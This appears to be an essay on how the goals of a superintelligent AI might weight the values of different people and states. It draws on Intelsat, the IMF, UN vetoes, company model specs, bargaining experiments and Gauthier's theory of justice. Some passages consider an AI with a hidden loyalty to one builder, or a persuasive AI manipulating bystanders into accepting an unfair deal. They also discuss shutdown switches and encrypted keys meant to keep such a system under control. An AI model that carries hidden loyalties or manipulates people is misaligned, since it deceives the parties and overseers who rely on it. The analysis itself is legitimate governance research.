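If superintelligence creates enormous wealth, the powerful can give everyone a good life at very little cost to themselves. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which would take only about six doublings. They argue that the priority is then to keep generosity from falling to zero. If a state is rich enough, it may hardly matter whether it gives away 0.1% or 10%.

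If the project in the running example yielded 100,000 units instead of 100, a 0.1% share would give Bystanders 100 units, more than the 90 they would get from an equal division of the original total. Builder and Blocker would keep the other 99,900. Abundance therefore supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone but still allows a great deal of inequality above it.

A small weight may not secure that minimum, because a weighted sum can give everything to whoever has slightly more weight, so bystanders need a guaranteed share. A small weight works better when the powerful run out of things they want. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mainly about giving people the meat they want and only slightly about animals. As the economy grows, even that slight concern will eventually lead the planner to discourage factory farming.

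Abundance helps least when people want incompatible worlds, as the investor with plans for the galaxies might. Extra wealth also can't satisfy both someone who wants no artificial person anywhere to suffer and someone who wants the freedom to treat artificial people as property. Bostrom and colleagues limit their argument to values that a small fraction of resources can satisfy and that face little opposition except over the resources they use. The argument is good within those limits, which cover much of what people need for a decent life.

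### Moral public goods

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a reason to spread power widely even if the powerful are fairly selfish. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that nobody values enough to pay for alone.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with happy civilizations that everybody values a little. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilizations, so on their own they all choose simulations. If they all agree to switch, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies that are each worth a thousandth as much to them, so the outcome is a thousand times better by everyone's own standards.

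Forethought also works through an example with $100 trillion to spend and up to 10 billion people. Once their basic needs are met, each person values a dollar spent on their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
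| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone coordinates, each dollar a person gives up produces $10 billion of spending on the shared good, which is enough to outweigh their preference for simulations. With fewer than 5 billion people, each dollar would produce too little spending to outweigh that preference.

Coordination is difficult because each person would prefer the others to pay. One stubborn person can block a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, and if only 90% have to sign, people are tempted to leave it to others. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for.

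An AI that maximized a weighted sum could avoid the problem by adding up everyone's small valuations itself. In Forethought's second example, equal weights would make the shared good score twice as high as anyone's simulations. But if one person had more than twice the equal weight, that person's simulations would score higher than the shared good, and the AI would devote everything beyond basic needs to those simulations. A modest bonus for a single contributor could therefore deprive everyone else of nearly all of the shared good. The switch is abrupt because both goods have constant returns.

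The argument holds only if people share some values and those values are good. A large coalition might agree to fund excessive punishment, for example. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their money on moral causes, as Forethought thinks many do now, coordination doesn't increase that fraction. Spreading power can reduce spending on shared goods if each person has private needs to satisfy first, because one ruler's needs take fewer resources to satisfy than a billion people's.

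Even when the argument works, it doesn't always require including everyone. If people value their own projects a few thousand times as much as the shared good, tens of thousands of equally powerful people could be enough to fund it. The rest of humanity would benefit only if they happened to want what those people wanted.

### The powerless and the case for a smaller group

Arbital argues that it is morally right to include young children and uncontacted tribes because they will have to live in the resulting future. The same reason covers people in cryonic storage, if anyone can revive them. Arbital adds that including everybody keeps the boundary simple, but it offers little further argument for the moral reason to someone who doesn't already accept it.

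Another reason for builders not to impose their values is that those values may be wrong. Arbital asks whether builders who programmed in their current definition of liberal democratic values would want to be stuck with it a million years later. This is a good argument for leaving room for moral change, but it doesn't show that everyone should have equal weight. As Yudkowsky concedes, builders could use the same worry to justify extrapolating only their own values. If their wiser selves chose to include everybody else, the result might be much the same. If they didn't, everyone else would suffer from the mistake.

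One could also choose a small group for its good judgement, such as winners of Nobel Prizes in the sciences. A few hundred minds would be much easier to study than eight billion, and a group with similar values might be more likely to reach a clear result. If most people had cruel wishes, a well-chosen group might produce a better future for everyone.

But scientific talent is poor evidence of moral character, and people with similar backgrounds could share the same blind spots. Choosing people for their values also requires a standard of good values, which is what the group was supposed to provide. Baum finds a similar circularity in the claim that large crowds make wiser choices, because judging this requires an independent standard. Neither side can prove its case by pointing to results it likes, since each would need such a standard to show that those results are good.

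If the difficulty is only practical, a lottery would be fairer than a prize committee. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a view held by 10% of humanity would usually have between 8% and 12% support. But a people of one million would have no member in the sample about 88% of the time, although each of them had the same chance of selection as anyone else. A sample of a million people would include about 125 of them.

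## Whether power-based weights would be agreed and kept

Someone can accept the moral case for equal weight and still doubt that powerful people would agree to it. In an online exchange in November 2025, one participant thought equal weight for everyone on Earth was so unlikely that it was hardly worth discussing as a practical option. The participant expected that if humans keep control of AI at all, a few powerful people, some representing whole nations, would negotiate an ad hoc division. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, found that outcome implausible too. Habryka thought that openly unequal terms would alarm the people who stood to lose, that some of them would race to build the AI first, and that the fight would probably ruin the future for everyone.

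The two disagree more about what would happen than about what would be good. Habryka cares much more about avoiding the fight than about the exact weights, and would support another division if people could agree on it more easily.

### One person, one vote as a focal point

Habryka favors equal weighting because it is the most obvious Schelling point, or focal point, so people could converge on it without haggling. One exception invites others, since if vegans insist on counting animals, other people can insist on counting future generations, their ancestors or God. If each group refuses to join until it gets its way, there is no agreement, and the powerful win by default. Another participant therefore thought the existence of powerful people was a reason to rally around equality, since everyone the powerful might push aside could defend the same simple rule.

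Habryka added that outsiders would want to inspect the AI's instructions, which also favours a simple rule. This is true, but "65% for Builder and 35% for Blocker" is as easy to inspect as an equal split. Simplicity favours equal weights mainly when there are many parties, because a long list of negotiated weights gives each of them something to dispute.

The sceptic knew of no bargaining problem that people had ever solved by weighting everyone in the world equally. Habryka replied that much of humanity already governs itself in a way surprisingly close to one person, one vote. A third participant answered that governments had extended rights to ordinary people largely because they needed those people's work and ideas. AI could remove that need. China, which many American politicians expected to become more democratic as it grew richer, shows that a government can have growth without giving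 up control. If the third participant's explanation is even half right, the success of democracy so far is weak evidence that the owners of a superintelligence would share control of it.

Someone also pointed out that countries don't hold referendums on when to fire nuclear weapons. Habryka thought the comparison unfair because leaders may have to make a nuclear decision in minutes, whereas people could take their time choosing an AI's values. But leaders seldom hold referendums on slow decisions either.

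A more serious problem is that several different equal divisions are focal points. In the running example, an equal division per person gives Builder, Blocker and Bystanders 1, 9 and 90 units, while an equal division per party gives each of them a third. If only Builder and Blocker are negotiating, the obvious equal division is 50–50, with nothing for Bystanders. Negotiators may well be drawn to equality, but they are likely to divide equally only among themselves.

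### How joint bodies divide votes

No international body has ever set the goals of a powerful AI, but several have had to divide control over other things among countries of very different strength. Their rules show what such countries have been willing to agree to.

| Body | Basis for votes | Position of a leading member |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Mostly the size of each economy | The United States can block the biggest decisions |
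| Intelsat from 1964 | Use of the satellite system | The United States had 60.1% |
| Intelsat from 1973 | Use, with a cap | The United States could have at most 40% |
| CERN | One vote per country | Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has one vote |
| UN Security Council | One vote per member, plus five vetoes | Each permanent member can block almost any substantive decision |

The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble. India has more than four times as many people and about 2.6% of the votes. The most important decisions, including changes to members' quotas, need 85% of the votes, so the United States can veto them.

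The participation argument worked in practice in 1945, when the victors of the Second World War made their vetoes a condition of creating the United Nations. Many smaller countries disliked the vetoes but signed anyway, because the alternative was an organization without the great powers, or no organization.

Countries do agree to power-based votes, but those votes don't always keep matching power. Britain and France still have their UN Security Council vetoes after eighty years, while India and Japan have none, and nobody can remove a veto without its holder's consent. China has about 6% of the IMF's votes but produces about a sixth of the world's output. In 2010, IMF members agreed to shift some votes towards China and other growing economies, but the US Congress held up the change for five years. A power-based division of votes can last because it lets the countries it favours block later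 changes, even after they have lost the power that justified their share.

Countries don't always insist on votes in proportion to what they pay. On CERN's council, Germany's vote counts the same as Bulgaria's, though Bulgaria pays well under 1% of the budget. But a country that loses a vote at CERN has little to fear, because CERN does particle physics and publishes the results. It is therefore a poor guide to what a government would accept if the losers might end up under the winners' control.

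The Council of the European Union probably comes closest to weighting votes by population. Many of its decisions need the support of 55% of member states, which must together contain 65% of the EU's population. This rule, which still counts states as well as people, came only after decades of integration among fairly similar democracies.

### Intelsat and an AI project modelled on it

Intelsat was founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its voting rules. Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, estimated from telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, which helped the United States because of places like Hawaii and Guam. The US share of the vote, 60.1%, would shrink as new members joined but could never fall below 50.5%.

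The Americans still couldn't decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't block it for ever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

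The European governments got access to the technology and a real say, although on a simple view of bargaining their poor fallback should have got them very little. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized that they didn't have the technology to make the threat credible. They still had something to offer, because the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed ground stations on other countries' soil. Forethought notes that the United States had committed itself to a joint system before it even consulted its partners.

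The first agreement was temporary. The United States accepted that it would probably get worse terms later in return for starting quickly on good ones. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40% and ended an American company's management of the system. This is the best precedent for a leading power giving up some control on schedule. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, but it stayed small, so unequal votes didn't lead to much of a race. Satellites also didn't threaten to make one country supreme.

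Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this history into a proposal, "Intelsat for AGI". Members would stop training the most advanced models elsewhere and pay companies to develop AGI for the project. Equity, and with it votes, would go to four groups:

| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founding members | 15% in total |
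| Countries "in good standing" | 10%, half of it equally per country and half by population |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

Countries would be in good standing if they didn't attack members or train frontier models without permission. The United States' 52% is about 12 times its share of the world's population. Only the 5% of equity allocated by population comes close to counting people equally, though it goes to governments.

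The United States could settle most questions alone. Decisions about what the AI should value, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to any single country or person, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade five of the others. But companies that bought equity wouldn't get votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. The only remaining check on it would be the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that requirement out.

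The list of founders looks a lot like the ad hoc division that the sceptic predicted. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany get seats because the chip industry depends on them. New Zealand gets one because it already shares intelligence with the United States. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and could obstruct the project, but the designers leave it out because its presence might keep China from joining.

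Forethought admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries some control. It lists reasons for the United States to accept, such as shared costs and a secure supply of chips, and threats that others could make, from withholding chip-making machines to attacking data centres. Since the United States would keep control of most decisions, a small threat might be enough to bring it in.

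That is plausible, but it also limits what the threats can achieve. They may be enough to win a minority vote but not an equal one. American leaders also may not feel much pressure. The proposal has its best chance if they expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly, and Forethought thinks they probably won't.

Governments can find it hard to agree on much less than a set of weights. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which has no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If the two leading countries won't sign a declaration that requires so little, a treaty on what AI should value is a long way off. We can't infer from their absence which weights they would want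 in such a treaty.

### Who sets AI values today

For now, nobody negotiates these weights. The companies that build the models decide what the models should value, and publish documents explaining their decisions.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values in order to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within whatever room is left.

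OpenAI's boundaries rank above users' preferences instead of being weighed against them, so even a million users with strong preferences can't override one. Within those boundaries, users have a lot of influence. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which a model comparing job offers may take into account that the user once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

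Under the Spec, the model should avoid harming people who are neither developers nor users, and should consider their circumstances. This gives them some protection but no say, which is roughly the position of Bystanders in the running example.

OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". It invites the public to comment on the Spec, but it decides what to do with the comments. The latest revision doesn't seem to have changed this arrangement much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it philosophically and practically similar to the old version.

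In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the document the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for its Claude models. It lists five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors, so the AI has had some part in writing its own values, while nearly all of the people who will live with it have had none. Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and of the businesses that build on Claude. Shany credits the company with being open about this, but finds it unclear where its more specific guidelines come from.

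Anthropic can also revise the constitution as it sees fit, and expects to. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz says he would like Anthropic to promise that it will always consult Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and the latest version of Claude Opus before making changes, and will announce it publicly if it overrides either of them. This would give them a right to be heard but no power to block changes. He doesn't ask for anything as strict as the US Constitution's requirement that three quarters of the states approve an amendment.

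At present the builder holds nearly all of the formal power, a more unequal division than the sceptic predicted. Others may tolerate this partly because the stakes are still limited. A user who dislikes one company's values can switch to a competitor, and the companies keep changing the documents. OpenAI, for example, published two versions of its Spec within about ten weeks. With a single superintelligence whose goals were fixed, there would be no competitor to switch to and no later revision.

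Participants in the 2025 exchange disagreed about how much we can learn from the present arrangement. One thought that companies would probably use the same process for the AI that matters most, so today's discussions are the ones that count. Another guessed that negotiations over the long-run future would be different. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It doesn't explain how society would decide or how much weight each person would get.

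### What people do when they bargain

The Nash solution assumes that negotiators make full use of their fallbacks. Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich tested this in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013). Pairs of people divided one of two sums of money, the larger four times the smaller. Both people knew what each would get if they failed to agree. These fallbacks were unequal and changed from round to round, as did the partners. In one version the two made simultaneous demands, and in another they bargained freely.

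If the parties are risk-neutral, the theory predicts that each extra unit of fallback raises a party's share by half a unit. Shares moved in the predicted direction but by much less, in both versions and for both sums. Risk aversion couldn't explain this result, but concern for the other person's payoff could.

In the running example, Builder's fallback is 30 units higher than Blocker's, so the Nash solution gives Builder 65 units, 15 more than an even split. If negotiators responded only half as strongly as the theory predicts, Builder would get 57.5. Power would still matter, but a realistic forecast would be closer to equality between the bargainers than the Nash solution is. The experiment included no bystanders, so we can't infer from it whether Builder and Blocker would leave anything for them. People dividing small sums in a laboratory may also be kinder than officials whose job is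 to get the best terms for their country.

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Alexander Cappelen and colleagues studied how people divide money they have produced themselves. Norwegian students chose how much to invest, and luck determined whether their investment doubled or quadrupled. Each student then proposed how to divide the combined total with a partner. For example, one student might invest 200 and quadruple it to 800, while the other invests 100 and doubles it to 200.

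| Idea of fairness | Division of the 1,000 | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Divide equally | 500–500 | About 44% |
| Reward investment but not luck | 667–333 | About 38% |
| Each keeps what their money earned | 800–200 | About 18% |

The students also kept extra for themselves, so the percentages had to be estimated with a statistical model of what they thought fair. The last two ideas reward contribution in different ways, and more than half of the students held one or the other. None of the three ideas gives anyone more for being able to spoil the project, though the students couldn't do that in the experiment.

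A third experiment compared two ways of combining preferences. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to imagine that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals, each with different benefits for three groups of equal size. In one case, the proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
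|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding up the benefits favours the second proposal, while multiplying them, as the Nash solution does, favours the third. The two methods disagreed in 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios that used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101, and in about 17% of scenarios when the amounts could be anything from 1 to 101. Participants saw the numbers alone, with either of two kinds of chart, or with both charts, and each of these four conditions had 102 people. When the methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the largest product of benefits as the best compromise.

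This finding supports using the Nash product in an AI, but it doesn't support weights based on power. The groups were the same size and had the same fallback, so the product mainly protected whichever group would otherwise get almost nothing. The participants also had no stake in the result they were judging. If Builder had a fallback of 40 and Bystanders had none, the same formula would start from that inequality. Moore and colleagues didn't test whether people would still find the result a good compromise.

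### Hidden and exaggerated power

To base weights on power, the parties must know how powerful each of them is. A party can gain by exaggerating its fallback, but uncertainty about power can wreck a deal even when nobody makes a false claim.

Suppose Builder's secret research has gone either moderately well, so that it could secure 40 units alone, or very well, so that it could secure 70. Blocker doesn't know which, and can make one final offer. An offer of 70 units (or a fraction more) is certain to succeed and leaves Blocker with 30. An offer of 40 leaves Blocker with 60 if Builder is weak. If Builder is strong, it walks away and Blocker gets its fallback of 10. With p for the chance that Builder is weak, the low offer is worth

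60p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 50p

to Blocker. This is more than 30 whenever p is above 0.4. If Blocker thinks there is a 70% chance that Builder is weak, it should therefore make the low offer, and 30% of the time the talks will fail. Both could have gained in those cases too, because a strong Builder and Blocker have only 80 units between them when they work separately.

Builder has to prove that it is strong, since a weak Builder would also claim to be. But showing a rival its best model may help the rival copy it, and a state that proves it can break into a data centre also shows the owner what to repair. The parties' most important strengths may therefore be the ones they can't safely demonstrate. Equal weight per person, whatever its other faults, avoids this problem, because a census can show how many people a party has without revealing any secret capabilities.

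Developers do disclose some information. In its November 2026 statement, OpenAI complained that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers have comparable standards. It had paused work on its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It chose to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Rivals can use them to judge better where OpenAI stands, but they learn much less about what it could secure alone, which also depends on chips, allies and whether its next model is safe to use.

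### Disagreement over which rule is fair

Even if everyone's power were public, the parties could still disagree about what division it justifies. Builder might propose the Nash division of 65–35. Blocker might propose 50–50, arguing that the project needs both of them equally. It could even ask for 90 units because it has nine times as many people. If Builder won't take less than 65 and Blocker won't take less than 50, their demands come to 115 units and they fall back on 40 and 10, even if neither is greedy or dishonest.

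*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in AI systems that different owners train separately and then deploy to interact with each other. It represents each idea of fairness as a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the group. All reasonable, impartial formulas agree on some choices. They favour payoffs of 15 and 10 over payoffs of 1 and 11, for example, because the first pair has the larger total, the larger product and the better result for the worse-off party. But in many games different formulas favour different outcomes, and each side can defend its choice on principle.

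One of their tests is a grid world in which a red player and a blue player collect coins. They can pick up a "cooperation" coin only by moving onto it together, and each can pick up a "disagreement" coin only if it matches their own colour. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more. A player who cares about equality will think it fair for the player who benefits less to take a disagreement coin now and then, but a player who cares only about the total will see that as cheating.

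Some of the systems used a form of tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates according to its own welfare function and punishes departures from it. If two such players have different welfare functions, each can punish behaviour that is fair under the other's. Stastny and colleagues found that methods that normally produce cooperation failed in games like this. They then built players that accept several welfare functions and look for one that both sides allow, and these players cooperated significantly more.

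This flexibility can be exploited. Suppose Blocker would accept either 50–50 or 65–35, while Builder would accept only 65–35. They agree on 65–35, so Builder gains by being stubborn. If Builder expects Blocker to be flexible, it has no reason to be flexible itself, but if both reason this way, the talks fail. Stastny and colleagues conclude that a basic trade-off remains between cooperating with many kinds of partner and being hard to exploit.

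Habryka's argument for focal points is strongest here. If the alternative is disaster, it doesn't matter much which rule the parties use, so they have good reason to pick one that everybody already knows. But equal weighting can be disputed too, just as power-based weighting can. People who agree on equality can still disagree about whether to count persons, states or the parties at the table, and each party can see in advance which version suits it best.

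### Keeping the deal once the AI works

Suppose Builder and Blocker overcome these obstacles and agree on 65–35. Blocker supplies its chips, and the AI is built on Builder's territory. Builder may then be able to take over the system and secure, say, 90 units, leaving Blocker with 2. If they renegotiate from these fallbacks, the Nash solution gives Builder 94 and Blocker 6.

Blocker can foresee this and would get 10 units by staying out, so it refuses to join, and Builder gets 40 units instead of 65. Both lose because Builder can't credibly promise to do something it will later have a reason not to do. The political scientist James Fearon argued that commitment problems like this one and hidden information are central to explaining why rational states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. In the worst case, a party that expects to become weaker may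 attack while it still can.

The problem was easier for Intelsat because the United States still needed other countries' business and ground stations when the time came to renegotiate. Under the plan for an AI version, members would make permanent arrangements within five years after AGI arrives, or by 2045 if that came first. By then the leading country might not need its partners for anything, so a promise to renegotiate is worth most to whichever member expects to be stronger at that point.

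The plan therefore includes physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to consent before the model could be used. These safeguards would have to keep working even against a government that the AI itself might be helping.

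How reliable a shutdown needs to be depends on the deal. Suppose Builder gets 90 units if it seizes the AI and nothing if the others shut the AI down. Builder does better by keeping its word if its agreed share is larger than 90 multiplied by the chance that the shutdown fails.

| Builder's agreed share | How often a shutdown must succeed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 65 (Nash division) | 28% of the time |
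| 50 (equal split between the two) | 44% |
| 40.5 (individual fallbacks first, the rest per person) | 55% |
| 1 (equal division per person) | 99% |

This seems to me the best argument for the realism of power-based weights.

A deal needs less policing the more it gives the party that could break it. An equal division per person gives powerful parties nothing extra for their power, so it would need safeguards that almost never fail.

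But the argument favours whoever could seize the AI, who may not be the party that was strongest when the talks began or the one that contributed most. It also assumes that the safeguards don't change the bargaining, but they may. If Blocker can reliably shut the system down and leave both sides with nothing, both fallbacks are zero and a new round of bargaining would give 50–50, so Blocker has its own reason to reopen the deal. Requiring several countries to act together, as Bostrom suggests for the keys in his model, makes this pressure harder to apply, but it also makes a shutdown less likely to happen in time.

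The parties could also put the agreed division into the AI's own goals and make those goals very hard to change. If this worked, Builder couldn't break the deal by taking over the data centres, because the AI would go on serving both parties. But Blocker would have to be sure before the launch that the AI had the agreed goals and no hidden loyalty to Builder, and methods for checking this are still imperfect. The parties would also lose the chance to correct a mistake. The Security Council has kept the power relations of 1945 for eighty years with only a rule about amendments to protect them, and an AI with goals this hard to change could preserve the balance of power on its launch date for much longer.

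## Whether an agreement that reflects power can be just

Suppose Builder and Blocker settle on 65 units for Builder, 35 for Blocker and none for Bystanders. A forecaster might say this was bound to happen, given who could obstruct whom. Blocker's adviser might say Blocker was prudent to accept, since it could get only 10 units alone. Neither has claimed that the division is fair in the sense that each party got what it was due.

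An agreement can be predictable, prudent or fair without being all three. A powerful government might insist on openly unequal terms and, as Habryka fears, start a race that ruins the future for everyone. Those terms would be predictable but imprudent. In Luban's example, it is prudent for Poor to take $100 of the $1,000, but most people still find the split outrageous. A fair division might also be one that no powerful party would sign.

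The difference still matters after the parties have signed. If the 65–35 division is fair, Bystanders have no complaint and nobody needs to reopen it. If it was only the best deal available, the parties may have been right to sign, but they should improve it when they can and avoid making it permanent in the AI's goals.

People may accept an arrangement as legitimate even if it isn't. Many smaller countries accepted the great powers' vetoes in 1945 because they preferred a United Nations with vetoes to none, but their acceptance doesn't show that the great powers had a right to them. McPherson argues in *Fairness as a Dummy Concept* that a stable society may contain many people who comply without adopting its values.

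Acceptance would be even weaker evidence if a very persuasive AI had helped produce it, for instance by convincing Bystanders that they deserved nothing. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* guards against this by requiring agreements to be free from deception, manipulation and coercion.

### Justice as mutual advantage

Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, tried to show without any moral premises that prudence and fairness coincide when people can gain by cooperating. He doesn't claim that someone who takes the largest piece of cake because they want it would really prefer to share.

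His example is a group of factories that release waste into the air. Each saves money by polluting, whatever the others do, but the pollution costs them more in total than cleaner disposal would. AI developers who skimp on safety testing to keep up with each other could be in the same position. They would all gain from a suitable agreement, but they would need to settle its terms and then have a reason to keep it.

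To settle the terms, Gauthier measures how much of its possible gain each party gives up. A party's relative concession is

c = (m − u)/(m − d),

where d is its fallback, u is what the proposal gives it, and m is the most it could get if everyone else received only their fallbacks. A party that gets everything it could have hoped for concedes 0, and one that gains nothing concedes 1. The rule, minimax relative concession, picks the proposal that makes the largest concession as small as possible.

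Between Builder and Blocker, m is 90 for Builder and 60 for Blocker.

| Builder–Blocker division | Builder's concession | Blocker's concession |
|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 20% | 80% |
| 65–35 | 50% | 50% |
| 50–50 | 80% | 20% |

Someone has to concede at least half, or there will be no agreement. If conceding half were irrational for Builder, it would be irrational for Blocker too, since Gauthier assumes both reason the same way. They would then lose the gains from cooperating. Neither needs to concede more than half, because 65–35 is available.

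Gauthier thinks this division is also fair. At 80–20, Builder gets 80% of its possible gain only because Blocker accepts 20%, which is less than anyone needed to accept. Builder therefore profits at Blocker's expense.

The argument depends heavily on the parties being equally rational. But equally rational parties can still differ in their patience or their fear that talks will break down, and so in how much they will concede. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) adds that the rule amounts to equal relative gains only if more assumptions hold than Gauthier originally thought. It also discusses whether the social inequalities that the bargainers treat as fixed are acceptable.

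Gauthier still has to explain why anyone would keep the agreement. David Hume worried about a "sensible knave" who keeps most agreements but breaks one whenever it is profitable and safe. Gauthier answers that people can gain from agreements only if others expect them to keep their word, so it is rational to become someone who does. Koons (1994) explains that this argument assumes people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell, though not perfectly, who is trustworthy.

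An example shows how much translucency the argument needs. Say Builder would get 65 units if it kept the agreement and 90 if it seized the AI. If Blocker recognized that Builder planned to cheat, Blocker would stay out and Builder would get 40. Builder would then do better on average by planning to cheat only if Blocker would miss the plan more than half the time.

A rational party need not keep every agreement that beats its fallback. If everyone knows that Blocker will keep any deal worth more than 10 units, they will offer it 11. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, therefore defends a narrower kind of compliance, in which rational people are willing to keep terms that fairly reflect what each brings to the cooperation, but don't make themselves easy to exploit by promising to keep any others.

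### People with nothing to bargain with

Gauthier's rule gives Bystanders nothing, because Builder and Blocker don't gain by cooperating with them. Gauthier noticed this problem in 1979 and cited an especially harsh version from Hume. On Gauthier's reading, Hume thought questions of justice don't arise between humans and animals, between European colonists and Native Americans or, in many nations, between men and women, because the weaker side in each case couldn't make its resentment felt.

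Gauthier illustrates the problem with two islands. The Purple People live well and manage their resources carefully. The Green People have used up most of theirs and are close to collapse. When the Purples discover the Greens, they realize they could kill them all without serious retaliation.

The Purples disagree about what to do. The utilitarians among them want to give the Greens enough resources to maximize average well-being across the planet, although this means giving up their own comfortable way of life. Others want to trade with the Greens, starting from what each side has now. A third group would rather leave the Greens alone because it expects continuing inequality to cause more trouble than the trade is worth.

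The "Hobbists" want to kill the Greens and take their island. They argue that the Greens' present standard of living is the wrong baseline, because without an agreement the Purples would do best to wipe out the Greens. On the Hobbists' baseline, the Purples have nothing to gain from an agreement, and questions of justice don't arise.

Gauthier thinks the Purples should either trade with the Greens or leave them alone. But he admits that mutual advantage can't rule out the Hobbists' plan to kill the Greens, unless the Purples happen to care about them. Many people would say that killing the Greens is wrong even if no Purple cares about them, and Gauthier agrees. So he needs something besides bargaining to explain why.

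The example is uncomfortably close to what could happen if the owners of a superintelligence no longer needed anyone else's work. In the running example, Builder and Blocker only ignore Bystanders. If Bystanders had land or minerals that the other two wanted, they could lose much more than a share of the benefits because of their lack of power.

### Gauthier's proviso

In 1986, Gauthier added a rule about fallbacks, which he called the proviso. It bars people from making themselves better off by making others worse off, unless they would otherwise suffer a loss themselves. Gains that break the rule don't count towards a party's fallback. The rule excludes the threat-based fallbacks that Harsanyi had used. It also excludes the economist James Buchanan's baseline, which is whatever would happen without cooperation, because that could include plunder.

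The proviso can count against Builder as well as Blocker. Suppose Builder could get 30 of its 40 solo units only by exposing other people to a risk without compensating them. Without those units, Builder's fallback is 10, the same as Blocker's. The two then split the remaining 80 units equally and end up with 50 each.

Builder gets 15 units less than before, and all 15 go to Blocker, even if most of the people at risk are Bystanders. The proviso forbids harming Bystanders but doesn't make them parties to the bargain. If the joint project would also put them at risk, Builder and Blocker must make it safer or compensate them. If 12 units were enough compensation, Builder and Blocker would divide the other 88 and get 44 each. If they could make the project safe instead, Bystanders would have no claim to anything.

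To apply the proviso, we also need to know what counts as making someone worse off. One test compares how they fare with how they would have fared if the other party had never existed. By this test, a chip maker that refuses to sell to Builder does not make it worse off, but a saboteur does. This gives a principled reason to treat refusal and sabotage differently.

Other cases are harder. If an official refuses to issue a permit, the answer depends on whether the permit would still be needed without the official. Blocker could also argue, much as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that sabotage falls under the exception because Builder's AI would otherwise let Builder dominate Blocker.

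Builder also needs a reason to accept a rule that leaves it 15 units worse off. Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable. For example, if Blocker gets 47.5 units by threatening sabotage and then gives up its cyberweapons as part of the deal, Builder no longer has much reason to honor the deal. According to Gauthier, such arrangements depend on ideology, entrenched history or differences in technology, and these can change.

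Superintelligence is a difficult case for this argument because it could make a difference in technology permanent. The Greens would be dead, so the Hobbists wouldn't have to worry about them catching up. If a party is powerful enough, Gauthier's appeal to stability gives it little reason to accept the proviso. The rule against harming the weak is still a good one, but it seems to be a moral limit on bargaining rather than something bargaining can produce.

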